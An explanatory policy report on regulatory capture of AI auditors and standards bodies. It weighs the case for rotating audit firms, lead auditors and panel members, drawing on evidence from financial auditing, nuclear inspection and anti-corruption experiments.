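# Rotating AI audit panels and choosing who writes AI safety standards

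## What do AI audit panels and safety standards do, and what is capture?

An AI audit is an outside examination of whether a company that builds AI systems meets a stated standard or keeps its own published commitments. The auditors may work for a private firm, a non-profit or a government institute. Some sit on an audit panel, a group of technical experts who examine AI companies or their models, or advise the authority that examines them. A safety standard is a written requirement or method that auditors use to judge safety, and it may be voluntary or binding. Most current debate concerns frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models.

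Demand for such audits has grown quickly. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) describes calls for independent assessment from policymakers, industry leaders and advocates, and three US states have already laid some of the legal groundwork, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. Behind these calls is the complaint that developers assess their own work. Government institutes in Britain and the United States have tested models before release, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that the institutes found problems which developers then fixed. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) therefore slightly overstates the problem when it says that safety claims about AI rest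 entirely on tests the company ran or assessors the company picked. But *Frontier AI Auditing* adds that developers can still heavily influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that draws on non-public information.

An auditor usually works from the developer's safety framework, a published document that lists the severe risks the company tests for and explains what it will do when a model reaches a risk threshold. *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI's early version covered cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and models acting autonomously. The FRONTIER Act, a bill that reached the US House of Representatives in July 2026 and went to committee, would require large developers to have these frameworks. According to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of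 Rep. Trahan, 2026), each framework would have to cover thresholds for catastrophic risk, protection of the model against theft, responses to incidents, and decisions about releasing a model or using it inside the company.

### One promise, four jobs

Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test each model before release for whether it could help someone make a biological weapon, and to hold the model back if that help crosses a threshold. The public can rely on this promise only if four separate jobs are done: writing the standard, checking the company against it, licensing the checkers and enforcing the result. People who argue about "AI audits" often mean different jobs.

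Someone has to write the standard because the promise leaves nearly everything open, including how much help is too much, whether to compare the model with a textbook or a search engine, whether the testers should be biologists or novices, and how hard they must try to get round the model's refusals. The developer can settle these questions itself, an industry association could write one test for all its members, or a government agency or an independent board could write the test. Brundage and colleagues find no criteria for auditing frontier AI that are both universally accepted and sufficiently detailed, so an auditor has to assemble them from regulations, industry practice and the developer's own commitments.

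Standards also need continual revision. Manheim and colleagues point out that within a year ChatGPT ran on several different models and gained the ability to handle images, so a standard written for the original product would have missed most of what it became. A model can also become more dangerous without changing, because better biological design tools become available. Manheim and colleagues conclude that a standing board should keep revising the standards, and that having many fixed, inconsistent standards does harm.

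Checking is a different skill, which Brundage and colleagues split into verification, which confirms whether a specific claim is true, and evaluation, which measures the properties of a model or company. To verify the biological promise, an auditor would check whether the developer ran the test before release, on the model it actually released, and reported the score correctly. To evaluate, the auditor would run its own tests or judge whether the developer's test was any good. Both need access to material that the public cannot see. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that some third-party work is less about evaluating safety claims than about designing specialised tests or adding staff in busy periods. A biologist whom the developer hires to write test questions, for example, is not auditing the developer.

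Someone must also decide who is qualified to audit. Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, proposed that governments license private regulators and require companies to buy their services. A US draft bill of June 2026 has a similar arrangement. The director of a federal centre would license and oversee "independent verification organizations" (IVOs), which large developers would have to retain, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Licensing auditors requires a second kind of standard. A safety standard sets limits for the developer, such as how much biological help is too much, while an auditing standard specifies what evidence the auditor must gather and how independent the auditor must be. *Independent Evaluations*, from the NTIA, a US government agency, calls for criteria for both the audit and the auditor.

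The last job is enforcement. If the developer skipped its biological test, an auditor can report it, but somebody else has to impose a penalty. Under the June draft, a violation would carry a civil penalty of $1 million, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Courts and regulators are the obvious enforcers, but insurers and government purchasing offices could also help by refusing to cover or buy a system that has not passed.

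One body can do several of these jobs, and a single law can split one job between different bodies. In the FRONTIER Act, as BillTrack50 summarises it, the developer writes its own framework and independent auditors check each year whether it complied. For the largest developers, licensed IVOs would also assess whether the framework is adequate to reduce catastrophic risk. The difference between compliance and adequacy matters a great deal in the biological case, because a developer can comply fully with a framework that promises only a weak test.

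### What capture means

Capture happens when a regulator, auditor or standards body drifts towards serving the industry it oversees. The economist George Stigler made the best-known early statement of the idea in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), where he argued that as a rule regulation "is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. One of his examples is the weight limits that American states put on trucks in the early 1930s, when railways were losing freight to them. Texas and Louisiana allowed a 14,000-pound payload for trucks that served one railway station, but only 7,000 pounds for trucks that served two or more and so competed with the trains. Carrigan and Coglianese observe in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that the article never used the phrase "regulatory capture". Political scientists had already described industry-friendly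 commissions in the 1950s.

Later definitions differ in breadth. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes Ernesto Dal Bó's 2006 definition, which covers any process by which special interests affect state intervention. That could include a company's well-argued letter. Carpenter and Moss's definition in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014) is much stricter. It requires that regulation repeatedly move away from the public interest and towards the industry's, and that the industry intended this and acted to bring it about. Intent is a sensible requirement for a historian who wants to assign blame, but it matters less to someone designing an audit, because an auditor who becomes lenient without any pressure from the developer will still pass an unsafe model. The looser term "drift" includes such cases.

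Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak capture from strong capture. Under weak capture, industry influence reduces the benefit of regulation, but the public is still better off than with none. Under strong capture, the public would be better off scrapping the arrangement or replacing it entirely. They expect weak capture to be common. A biological test that a developer has softened may still catch the worst models. An audit that catches nothing and still gives its approval could be worse than no audit, because customers and officials would rely on it.

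### The channels

Money is the channel of capture that most people think of. An agency may depend on fees from the firms it oversees, and its staff may hope for better-paid jobs there. *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak 2014) counts 148 former employees of US financial regulators who registered as lobbyists between 2009 and mid-2010. The evidence on whether such moves corrupt decisions is mixed. *Bridging the Expertise Gap* (Von Knebel) cites evidence that commissioners who later join industry become friendlier to it in their final year, but also studies in which companies preferred to hire the tougher regulators. In AI, shareholdings add to the problem. Brundage and colleagues note that many frontier AI experts own equity in the developers, so an auditor of the biological test might profit from the release. They recommend that lead auditors hold no direct stake in the company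 they audit, and that people who move between auditor and developer, in either direction, first serve a cooling-off period.

Kwak argues that regulators can be influenced without payment, because they more readily adopt the views of people who belong to their own group, have higher status or move in the same social circles. Some of the evidence comes from experiments. Swiss officers in training trusted members of their own platoon more than others, although the army had formed the platoons at random. In a bargaining game, players offered more money to people who had received a "star" for a trivia quiz, although the experimenters had in effect awarded the stars at random. Applying these results to regulators is an inference, and Kwak's most telling evidence is an anecdote. In 2010, staff setting up a new consumer protection bureau visited a large financial institution, where an executive introduced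 himself to someone he took for one of the visitors. The person replied, "No, I'm one of you," but worked for the bank's regulator.

An auditor may also depend on the company for information. Von Knebel describes two versions of this problem, in which the firm either overwhelms the regulator with complex material or passes on only a selection. The biological test is very vulnerable to selective disclosure because the developer holds the model, the test records and the detailed account of how an attacker might use the model, and has good reasons to keep that account private. An auditor who cannot ask for more than the developer offers will have only a summary to judge.

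Shared beliefs are harder to see. In *Central banks and financial crises*, Buiter (2008) described "cognitive regulatory capture", in which officials absorb the outlook of the firms they supervise "as if by osmosis", without bribes or threats. Kwak discusses this passage in describing what he calls cultural capture. AI auditors and developers may come from the same small pool of specialists, and if those specialists underrate a danger, even a scrupulous auditor may do the same.

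Finally, a company or industry may influence who gets appointed. A developer that chooses its own auditor can avoid the strict ones, and an industry with many seats on a panel can shape the panel's recommendations. Von Knebel gives the example of the European Union's expert group on AI guidelines, which had four ethicists among its 52 members and, in one participant's words, "extreme industrial weight". The number of ethicists proves little by itself, but more worryingly, the group dropped proposed red lines on autonomous weapons and the surveillance of citizens in favour of what industry representatives called a "positive vision".

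### Capture or honest agreement?

A regulator who sides with industry may simply think that industry is right. Kwak gives the example of Barbara Smiley, a Californian who sued Citibank in 1992 over credit card late fees. During the case, the bank's federal regulator proposed a rule that classed late fees as interest, which meant that only the law of South Dakota, where Citibank had put its card business, applied to them. The Supreme Court deferred to the regulator and the bank won. One can argue in good faith that sparing banks fifty sets of state rules makes credit cheaper for everybody, even though the regulator's action looks like capture.

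Carpenter and Moss set a demanding test for telling the two apart. Anyone alleging capture should give an account of the public interest that others could contest, show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interests, and show that deliberate action by the industry plausibly caused an appreciable part of that shift. Showing that the industry benefited is not enough, because good regulation can benefit industry too. In 1892 the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president to leave the new railway commission alone, because with age it would come to take the "business and railroad view of things". Writers on capture often cite this advice as an example, but it does not meet the test. Carpenter and Moss point out that it is an interested party's prediction, not evidence of what the commission went on to do.

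Cultural capture is even harder to prove, because the captured person sincerely holds the belief. Kwak (2013), in *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture*, called separating it from "plain old ideology" the hard part, and in *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016) fully conceded the difficulty. Suppose an auditor accepts the developer's view that a written quiz is a sufficient test for biological risk. The auditor may have weighed the evidence well, or may have absorbed the developer's views after too many years in its offices, and the signed report would be the same either way. Studies of auditors therefore have to rely on indirect signs, such as whether a different auditor finds more problems at the same company.

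### What can rotate

Rotation replaces auditors, whether people or firms, on a schedule, without requiring proof that they were captured. It can take four forms, which affect quite different things.

| What rotates | What changes for the developer in the example | What stays |
|---|---|---|
| The audit firm | After a fixed number of years it must engage another firm to check its biological testing | The developer may still choose and pay the new firm |
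| The lead auditor | A new person at the same firm directs the audit and signs the report | The firm, its files and its fee |
| The panel member | An expert leaves the panel when a fixed term ends and another takes the seat | The panel itself, and most of its members if the terms end in different years |
| The assignment | Its auditor moves to another developer, and one who has been auditing elsewhere arrives | The pool of auditors, who keep working and keep their skills |

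None of these affects the standard, so who checks AI companies has to be decided together with who writes the rules. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, calls for independence in both at once. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, however, are exploring a self-regulatory body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

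The biological standard might require only that the developer give the model a hundred multiple-choice questions. A new auditor with no ties to the company could sign off after confirming that the developer asked them and that the score fell below the threshold, even though nobody had found out whether the model could guide a novice through laboratory work. A much stricter standard might require long trials with novices on the exact model that the developer will release. A long-serving auditor could still accept the company's assurance that trials on an earlier version were close enough, and the new model would be released without trials of its own.

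## How is rotation supposed to prevent capture?

Most arguments for rotation start with money. An auditor who expects to keep a client for many years has more to lose by angering it than one who must leave soon. Rotation also separates people who might otherwise trade favours, and it means auditors know that somebody else will soon go through their files.

### The fees an auditor stands to lose

DeAngelo's *Auditor independence, 'low balling', and disclosure regulation* (1981) gives the classic account of the auditor's financial incentives, and Simunic and Stein's *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing* (1986) lays out its steps. A company's first audit costs more than later ones because the auditor has to learn how the business works. Audit firms competing for a new client therefore bid less than the first audit will cost them, a practice known as low-balling, and expect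 to earn the money back from later fees. If the client leaves early, the auditor never recovers that money, so a client that wants a favourable opinion can threaten to go elsewhere.

A fixed end date weakens a client's threat to dismiss its auditor. *Auditor tenure and rotation* (Lennox, 2014) gives the example of an auditor that expects to earn $10 a year from a client for ten years, or $100 in all. If the auditor must leave after five years, only $50 is at stake. That amount falls each year, to $10 when the auditor signs its fourth report and to nothing when it signs its fifth.

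This argument supports rotating audit firms, because a firm that changes only its lead auditor still hopes to collect the later fees. A panel member on a government salary has no client fees to lose.

DeAngelo also argued that an audit firm has a reason to resist pressure from a client, because giving in could lose it other clients if the truth came out. The other clients' fees act as a kind of bond for good behaviour, so firms with many clients should be more independent. Simunic and Stein objected that nobody had yet shown that auditors' costs fall much with experience. A specialist audit firm in frontier AI might have only four or five clients, so losing any one would hurt, and the firm would have little other income at stake if it gave in.

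Rotation can remove a reason to be honest. Summer (1998), in *Does Mandatory Rotation Enhance Auditor Independence?*, models companies that borrow money for safe or risky projects and auditors who tell lenders which kind each project is. Some auditors are incorruptible, but others weigh costs and benefits, and a company with a risky project can offer them a share of the interest it would save if they called the project safe. If the project then fails, lenders realise that the auditor is corruptible, and the company has to replace them. When engagements last two periods, corruptible auditors tell the truth at least some of the time in the first because they want to keep the profits of the second. If the law limits engagements to one period, they always call the risky project safe. Arruñada and Paz-Ares (1997), in *Mandatory Rotation of Company Auditors*, also expect rotation to weaken the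 incentive to be independent, at least for auditors with a range of clients.

Summer's result depends on failures becoming public. A loan default is hard to hide, but an AI model could be capable of helping someone build a biological weapon for years without anyone using it that way, and an auditor who accepted a weak test would keep a good reputation. In that case, reputation would give little protection even without rotation, and shortening the engagement would do less harm than Summer's model implies.

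### Favours between people who will meet again

Suppose a developer does an auditor a favor, and the auditor later overlooks a missing test. They cannot put this exchange in a contract, so each has to trust the other, which is easier if they expect to deal with each other again next year. In 1998 the German government ordered regular staff rotation in parts of the civil service vulnerable to corruption. Abbink (1999), in *Staff Rotation*, found no clear evidence that such a policy worked, and then tested it in a laboratory in Bonn. The journal version, *Staff rotation as an anti-corruption policy*, was published in 2004.

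Each session had 18 players, mostly students. Nine played firms and nine played officials, and the instructions never mentioned bribery. In every round a firm could offer an official between 1 and 9 talers, the experiment's currency, and paid 2 talers for making the offer. If the official accepted, the experimenters tripled the gift, and the pair had a 0.3% chance of being disqualified and losing everything they had won. The official then chose between an honest option, which paid the firm and the official 36 talers each, and a corrupt one, which paid the firm 56 and the official 30 but took 3 talers from each of the other 16 players.

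A firm that offered a bribe had to trust the official to return the favour. If the firm paid 6 talers and the official returned the favour, both ended the round with 48 talers. If the official took the money and then chose honestly, the official got 54 and the firm got 28. In a single encounter, a selfish official would take the money and choose honestly, so a sensible firm would offer nothing. But a firm that will meet the same official again can reward a favour in the next round, or stop paying if the official doesn't return one.

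Abbink compared two arrangements over 30 rounds. Data for the first came from an earlier experiment, in which 18 pairs, each a firm and an official, stayed together throughout. In the new sessions, a random draw re-matched firms and officials every round.

| | Fixed pairs | New pairs every round |
|---|---|---|
| Average offer (talers) | 2.93 | 1.65 |
| Rounds in which the official chose the corrupt option | 43.3% | 14.3% |
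| Average earnings per player per round (talers) | 29.59 | 32.22 |

The falls in bribe offers and corrupt choices were both statistically significant. Officials who took a bribe were also less likely to return the favour, but officials were no more likely to refuse one. Rotation therefore seems to have made bribes less reliable without making officials more honest. Even with rotation, firms offered bribes in about a third of rounds.

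Later experiments broadly agree. *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany* (Bühren, 2020) found that officials in both countries returned favours less often when they played with strangers, and that German firms anticipated this and offered less. *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle* (Fisar, Krčál and colleagues, 2020) studied officials who had committed themselves to returning bribes. Rotation did not change the share of firms that offered bribes, but officials accepted fewer of them and made fewer harmful decisions.

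Abbink's game differs from a panel of AI experts in several ways. His players were anonymous and changed partners every round, whereas experts in a small field know each other, and a developer could ask around about who had been helpful. An official in the game could see at once which option was honest and needed no training to choose it. Abbink points out that the design left out the cost of training officials and the problem that rotated officials know less about their current cases. Most importantly, the experiment was about bribes. An auditor who sincerely comes to share the developer's view of its biological test has made no bargain that rotation could break.

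### Someone else will read the file

An auditor who has approved the same test three years in a row has a personal reason to keep defending it, because admitting it was weak would reflect badly on the earlier approvals. Rotation replaces that auditor with someone who has no past approvals of the test to defend.

Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini (2008), in *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm*, found this pattern at a multinational bank in Argentina, where loan officers both managed loans to companies and rated the companies' riskiness from 1 (safest) to 5. The bank's policy was to move each company to a new officer after about three years. During the first two years, the ratings became more optimistic and less informative. After adjusting for other banks' ratings, the researchers found that companies rated 2 were no more likely to default than companies rated 1 at the end of the second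 year, but 28 percentage points more likely at the end of the third, when a handover was imminent. Ratings became more informative even where the bank did not move the company in the end, so the prospect of a successor was enough. Separate ratings that a computer produced from the companies' accounts showed no such change.

The officers' careers suggest why. An officer who downgraded a company in the third year went on to manage 15% fewer companies, but if a successor exposed the problem instead, the damage to the officer's career was two to four times as large. A new officer could report bad news in the first six months without hurting their career. But the oldest quarter of officers did not change their ratings as a handover approached, presumably because their reputations were already secure. This is a reason to be cautious about relying on rotation for AI panels, which may well recruit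 people who are already eminent.

The prospect of a successor disciplines a loan officer only if the bank can tell which of them was at fault. *Costs of Job Rotation* (Bhowal, Subramanian and Tantri, 2020) distinguishes information that others can check from information they can't. It argues that if a loan goes wrong and the evidence was mostly one officer's impression of the borrower, the bank can't say whether the old officer or the new one is to blame, so both may slack. AI audits produce both kinds of information. A successor can check whether the developer ran its biological test on the model it released, provided the logs survive. Whether the testers tried hard enough to get round the model's refusals is much more a matter of judgement.

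Lennox notes that an audit firm in its final year with a client may put in less effort and move its best people to clients it can keep, or may work harder because the next firm will see what it did. Studies of accounting have not settled which effect is stronger. The new auditor may notice things that the old one had stopped seeing, and Lennox expects this benefit to be larger when the whole team changes.

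### Which channels of capture does rotation reach?

Rotation is best suited to preventing capture through familiarity and favours, because both depend on particular people spending time together. Lennox describes auditors who come to trust a client's managers too much after years of working with them. Changing only the lead auditor does not fully solve this, since junior staff and audit managers do much of the work and stay on.

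The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has for decades had to manage how familiar its resident inspectors become with plant employees, because each inspector works at a single power plant and usually lives nearby. According to NRC's *Resident Inspector Program* (2022), the agency discouraged inspectors from joining social activities with plant employees and let them stay at one plant for no more than seven years. It also requires them to spend at least a week a year inspecting another site (NRC, 2026). Such short visits may provide some of the benefit of rotation without moving anyone permanently.

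Rotation doesn't prevent capture when the appointer is biased, because the appointer can replace one lenient firm with another. *Auditors and corporate governance* (2022) therefore treats independent appointment and mandatory rotation as separate reforms. Rotation also doesn't correct beliefs that the whole profession shares, because the next auditor will hold them too.

Rotation can also leave auditors more dependent on the company for information. An auditor new to a developer doesn't know which records exist, which employees will speak frankly, or how this year's test differs from last year's, and has to ask the company. Lennox adds that an auditor with only a few years to serve has less reason to learn these things. According to *NRC Needs Alternative to Mandatory Relocation for Maintaining Objectivity of Resident Inspectors* (1983), a report from GAO, Congress's audit office, inspectors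 needed one to two years to get to know a nuclear plant fully. The NRC was then moving them every five years, so they spent a large part of each posting at less than full proficiency. GAO agreed that moving inspectors helped objectivity, but feared that experienced ones would resign rather than relocate. The NRC had concluded that inspectors had generally stayed objective, though it had only limited means of measuring this. According to Safford's *Staff Requirements* (2025), the commission raised the limit from seven years to ten in 2025 because it was struggling to fill the posts.

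DeAngelo's *Auditor size and audit quality* (1981) defines audit quality as the probability, in the market's judgement, that an auditor will both discover a problem and report it. Rotation aims to improve reporting but may make discovery harder. Suppose a long-serving auditor discovers 80% of problems and reports 70% of those, which is 56% of all problems. A newcomer who discovers only 60% but reports 90% of those would report slightly fewer, 54% of the total. Overlap between auditors can reduce the loss in discovery, and the NRC typically allows about three months for an incoming inspector to work alongside the outgoing one.

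Another danger is that departing members need new jobs. On a nine-seat panel, three members return to the job market each year if terms last three years, but only one does if terms last nine. If the developers are the obvious employers, a member in the final year has good reason to stay friendly with them. A cooling-off period prevents members from going straight to a developer, but it makes the seat less attractive to anyone who needs the income. Reassigning auditors avoids much of the problem because they remain employed.

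### An illustrative calculation of term length

This example uses invented numbers to show how much the length of a term could matter. Suppose every panel member starts out independent and has a 10% chance each year of becoming sympathetic to the company, and sympathetic members never change back. After one year, 10% of members will be sympathetic. After two years, 19% will be, because the second year's 10% applies only to the 90% who were still independent.

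On a panel with staggered three-year terms, a third of the members have completed no years, a third have completed one and a third have completed two. In these groups, 0%, 10% and 19% of members are sympathetic, so the panel average is about 10%. With nine-year terms, some members have completed eight years, by which point 57% are sympathetic, and the panel average is 32%.

The recruits may not all be independent to begin with. If *s* is the share of the recruiting pool that is already sympathetic, *p* the yearly chance of becoming so and *T* the term in years, then:

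**sympathetic share = 1 − (1 − s) × [1 − (1 − p)^T] / (p × T)**

The term after the minus sign is the share of members who are still independent, which equals the share who arrived independent times the average chance that such a person has remained so. The table gives the results for a 10% yearly chance of capture. Its last column counts members as still learning for their first two years, based on the upper end of GAO's estimate for nuclear inspectors.

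| Term | Sympathetic, if all recruits are independent | Sympathetic, if 30% of the pool already is | Still learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0% | 30% | 100% |
| 3 years | 10% | 37% | 67% |
| 5 years | 18% | 43% | 40% |
| 9 years | 32% | 52% | 22% |

If 30% of the pool is sympathetic, no term length can bring the panel's average share of sympathetic members below 30%, because each new member has a 30% chance of being sympathetic on arrival. Shortening terms from nine years to three would still reduce sympathetic members from a majority to a minority on average, but two-thirds of the panel would then be learning the job.

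The result depends mostly on the 10% yearly rate. At 2% a year, if all recruits started out independent, the sympathetic share would be about 2% with three-year terms and 8% with nine-year terms, and the shorter term would hardly be worth the lost experience. If members reliably stayed independent for their first five years, five-year terms would protect the panel as well as three-year terms and leave it more experienced. Long terms would also look less harmful if members could regain their independence.

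The formula also assumes that the yearly chance is the same for any term length. Short terms could raise it by making members think about their next employer sooner. But if recruits start out independent, the chance would have to rise from 10% to about 36% a year before three-year terms did as badly as nine-year ones. Members may also influence each other, so that newcomers to a sympathetic panel drift faster than newcomers to an independent one.

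The size of the recruitment pool is a more serious worry. Over nine years, a nine-seat panel needs 27 recruits with three-year terms but only nine with nine-year terms. If filling the extra places meant recruiting experts with closer ties to the developers, and the share of recruits sympathetic to the developers rose from 30% to about 47%, the shorter term would lose its whole advantage. Short terms would also help an appointer who wanted a friendly panel. That appointer could fill every seat within three years, but only a third of them in that time if terms lasted nine years.

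## Did mandatory rotation improve financial audits?

Financial auditing probably has the longest record of mandatory rotation, as Italy began requiring listed companies to change their audit firms in 1975. Changing firms is expensive and leads the new auditor to examine different things, but studies disagree about whether it makes the accounts more reliable. In Italy, accounts seem to have become less reliable for about three years after each change. Changing only the partner who leads the audit, while keeping the firm, is much less disruptive. It has produced little measurable improvement in the United States and more in China.

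### Who has to rotate, and when

The current American rule comes from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Section 203 limits the lead partner on an audit, and the partner who reviews it, to five consecutive years with the same company. The SEC (2003), the US securities regulator, then limited partners to five or seven years, depending on their role. Congress did not limit how long a company could keep the same audit firm, after heavy lobbying by the accounting industry, according to Treasury & Risk's *A New Spin for Audit* (2011).

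The idea came back in 2011, when the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the audit regulator created by the act, considered requiring firm rotation too. Its chairman, James Doty, complained that the board's reviews kept finding "examples of seemingly unrestrained enthusiasm" among auditors, who ought to be sceptical. Richard Hatfield, a professor at the University of Alabama, replied that moving from partner rotation to firm rotation would achieve little. Most large audit firms and companies had opposed firm rotation since at least 2003 because they expected its costs to exceed its benefits. *Fresh-look effect of audit firm and audit partner rotations?* (Federsel, 2024) reports that this objection prevailed in the US, where regulators never adopted firm rotation.

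The European Union, by contrast, mandated rotation after the financial crisis. Its *Regulation (EU) No 537/2014* (2014) requires listed companies, banks and insurers to rotate both their audit firms and their lead partners.

| Where | Who must change | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Lead and reviewing partners | 5 years, then 5 years away |
| European Union | Audit firm | 10 years, then 4 years away |
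| European Union | Key partners | 7 years, then 3 years away |
| Italy, before the EU rule | Audit firm | 9 years, in three terms of 3 years |
| Spain, before the EU rule | Audit firm | Repealed before the rule took effect |
| South Korea, since 2019 | Audit firm | 6 years of free choice, then 3 years with a firm the regulator picks |

Member states can extend the European limit of ten years. They may let a company keep its audit firm for up to 20 years if it puts the work out to public tender after the first ten, or for up to 24 if it hires a second firm to audit jointly with the first. Accountancy Europe (2022) counted 18 countries that allowed an extension by tender, 15 of them by the full ten years. Many companies in those 15 countries can therefore keep an auditor for 20 years, almost as long as the 22-year average for large American companies in 2003, when they had no limit.

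### What auditors and companies expected

That American average comes from GAO's *Public Accounting Firms* (2003), a study that Congress ordered when it left firm rotation out of the 2002 act. GAO surveyed 97 audit firms, each with ten or more listed clients, and 74 replied. It also surveyed a random sample of 330 of the largest listed companies, where 201 chief financial officers and 191 audit committee chairs replied. Audit committees are the groups of directors who hire and oversee the auditor.

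About 79% of the audit firms and companies thought changing audit firms made an auditor more likely to miss something serious in the early years with a new client. Most also doubted that rotation would do much to relieve the pressure on the partner in charge. About 59% of the audit firms said they would probably move their most experienced staff to other clients as the firm's time with a company ran out, and acknowledged that this would raise the risk of a failed audit.

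Nearly all the audit firms expected a first-year audit to cost at least 20% more than later ones. Including the companies' own costs of choosing and briefing a new auditor, GAO estimated that a change could cost an extra 43% to 128% of a normal year's audit fee. That fee averaged about 0.04% of operating expenses at the large companies GAO checked, so even the highest estimate would have added only about 0.05% to operating expenses in the year of the change.

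The respondents had an interest in the result, since the rule would have bound them and the audit firms stood to lose clients they had held for many years. But most of the investors, regulators and consumer advocates GAO interviewed held similar views. GAO concluded that firm rotation "may not be the most efficient way" to make auditors more independent, and advised waiting to see how the other reforms worked.

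GAO also pointed out that a company forced to change auditors might have only one or two real alternatives. Four firms audited companies that made 99% of all public company sales, and many large companies would not consider anyone else. A firm also could not audit a company while selling it certain consulting services. Frontier AI developers could well face the same problem, because so few organisations have the skills to audit them.

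### What happened when firms had to leave

*Are there adverse consequences of mandatory auditor rotation?* (Cameran, Marra and Pettinicchio, 2015) found that departing firms in Italy did not reduce their effort, although the American firms had predicted that they themselves would. The departing firms did charge 7% more than normal in their final year. Incoming firms charged 16% less than normal while working 17% more hours, so they earned roughly 28% less per hour. Their later fees more than made up for the discount.

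This looks like the low-balling that DeAngelo described, and rotation brings it back every time a company reaches the limit. A new firm may therefore start under the same financial pressure that rotation is meant to remove.

Cameran and her co-authors also found that the quality of audited earnings was lower in the first three years after a change of auditor than in later years. Researchers often estimate earnings quality from accruals, the part of reported profit that has not yet arrived as cash, such as a sale that the customer will pay for next year. Every company has accruals, but a statistical model can predict how large they should be for a business of that kind. A large unexplained remainder, which accountants call discretionary accruals, may mean that managers have manipulated the figures and the auditor has let them.

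The weak early years may be due to audit firms' hope of reappointment as well as their inexperience. In Italy, an audit firm served a three-year term, which the company could renew twice. Zanella reports in *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation* that Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta found lower audit quality in the first and second terms than in the third. Inexperience does not explain the lower quality in the second term very well, because by then the firm had already spent three years with the company. Firms may have been stricter in the third term because they could no longer be reappointed. If so, a single long term without renewal would work better than several short ones. The comparison is imperfect, however, because only firms that the company had twice chosen to keep reached a third term.

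Other studies of firm rotation found smaller effects or none, according to Federsel's review of the research. Corbella and colleagues (2015) also studied Italy and found no change in quality when a company moved between two of the four largest audit firms, the "Big Four", but an improvement when it moved between two smaller firms. In Spain, Ruiz-Barbadillo and colleagues (2009) found that auditors who expected mandatory rotation were no more willing to issue a going-concern opinion, a public warning that a company may not survive. Spain repealed its rule before it took effect, so the study could test only the effect of expecting to be replaced, not what a replacement would have found. South Korea also tried ordinary firm rotation before it adopted its present system. Kwon and colleagues (2014) saw no effect on audit quality, whereas Kim and colleagues (2015) found better audits after forced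 changes than after voluntary ones.

### A new firm asks about different things

The European rule has given researchers a much larger sample. Auditors of listed companies in the EU must now publish their "key audit matters", the issues that mattered most in that year's audit, such as whether a company has overvalued a business it bought. Federsel compared each year's list with the previous one for 1,542 non-financial companies in 29 European countries between 2018 and 2022.

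| | No change | New partner, same firm | New firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual audits in the sample | 4,459 | 1,089 | 555 |
| Key audit matters per audit | 2.47 | 2.50 | 2.59 |
| Matters added since the previous year | 0.53 | 0.62 | 1.03 |
| Matters dropped since the previous year | 0.61 | 0.71 | 1.12 |
| Share of matters that were new | 19% | 22% | 37% |

After adjusting for factors such as company size, industry and country, Federsel found that a new firm raised the share of new matters by about 18 percentage points, and a new partner by only about 3. Forced and voluntary changes had similar effects, which seemed to last only for the year of the change.

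So a new firm does look at a company differently, but the lists don't show whether its audit is any better. New firms dropped about as many matters as they added. If the old auditor worried about unpaid customer bills and the new one worries about the value of a factory, either could be overlooking a real problem. Variety still has some value, because managers who can predict what an auditor will check know where to hide problems. The same would apply to an AI developer that had learned which tests its auditor always runs.

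Evidence on the European reform as a whole is harder to interpret. EUTRUST's *Did EU Audit Reform Deliver?* summarises a 2026 study in which Mnif and Bouassida found that discretionary accruals fell after the reform, which suggests better audits. But the same reform restricted the consulting work that auditors could do for clients, strengthened audit committees and expanded audit reports, so rotation may have contributed little to the fall. Companies with longer-serving auditors also had lower discretionary accruals. This counts against rotation, although companies with sound accounts may have less reason to change auditors.

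The EU also wanted more competition between audit firms. *A decade of EU audit reform* (Thomadakis, 2025) describes a significant fall in the number of auditors and a market that is still highly concentrated. In Federsel's sample, 72% of firm changes were from one Big Four firm to another.

### Changing only the partner

*Auditor rotation* (Cameran and Pettinicchio, 2026) reviews the most recent research and concludes that mandatory firm rotation has had limited or negative effects on audit quality, while partner rotation may offer a better balance. Partner rotation is less disruptive, but the evidence that it improves audits varies a good deal by country.

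The largest American study, Gipper, Hail and Leuz's *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*, found almost no improvement. It used confidential PCAOB data for 2008 to 2014, which, according to CPA Practice Advisor, covered about 3,300 clients of the six largest US audit firms and 2,385 forced partner changes. Audit quality did not decline as partners stayed longer, and new partners brought little of the benefit expected from a fresh perspective. Audit hours rose and fees fell after a change, but both effects gradually reversed.

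One reason may be that audit firms prepare for the handover by "shadowing", in which the next partner learns the job from the current one. This should prevent beginners' mistakes, but it also makes the new partner less likely to question how the audit was done. Most of the team also stays on. An earlier version of the study, *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation* (Gipper, Hail and Leuz, 2017), found that changes of audit firm and early partner changes were more disruptive than scheduled partner changes and more likely to affect quality.

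Lead partners in the American study had to leave after five years, so the study can't show whether they would have become lenient by their tenth. It gives no reason to think that five years is too long, but it is only weak evidence that partners could safely stay much longer.

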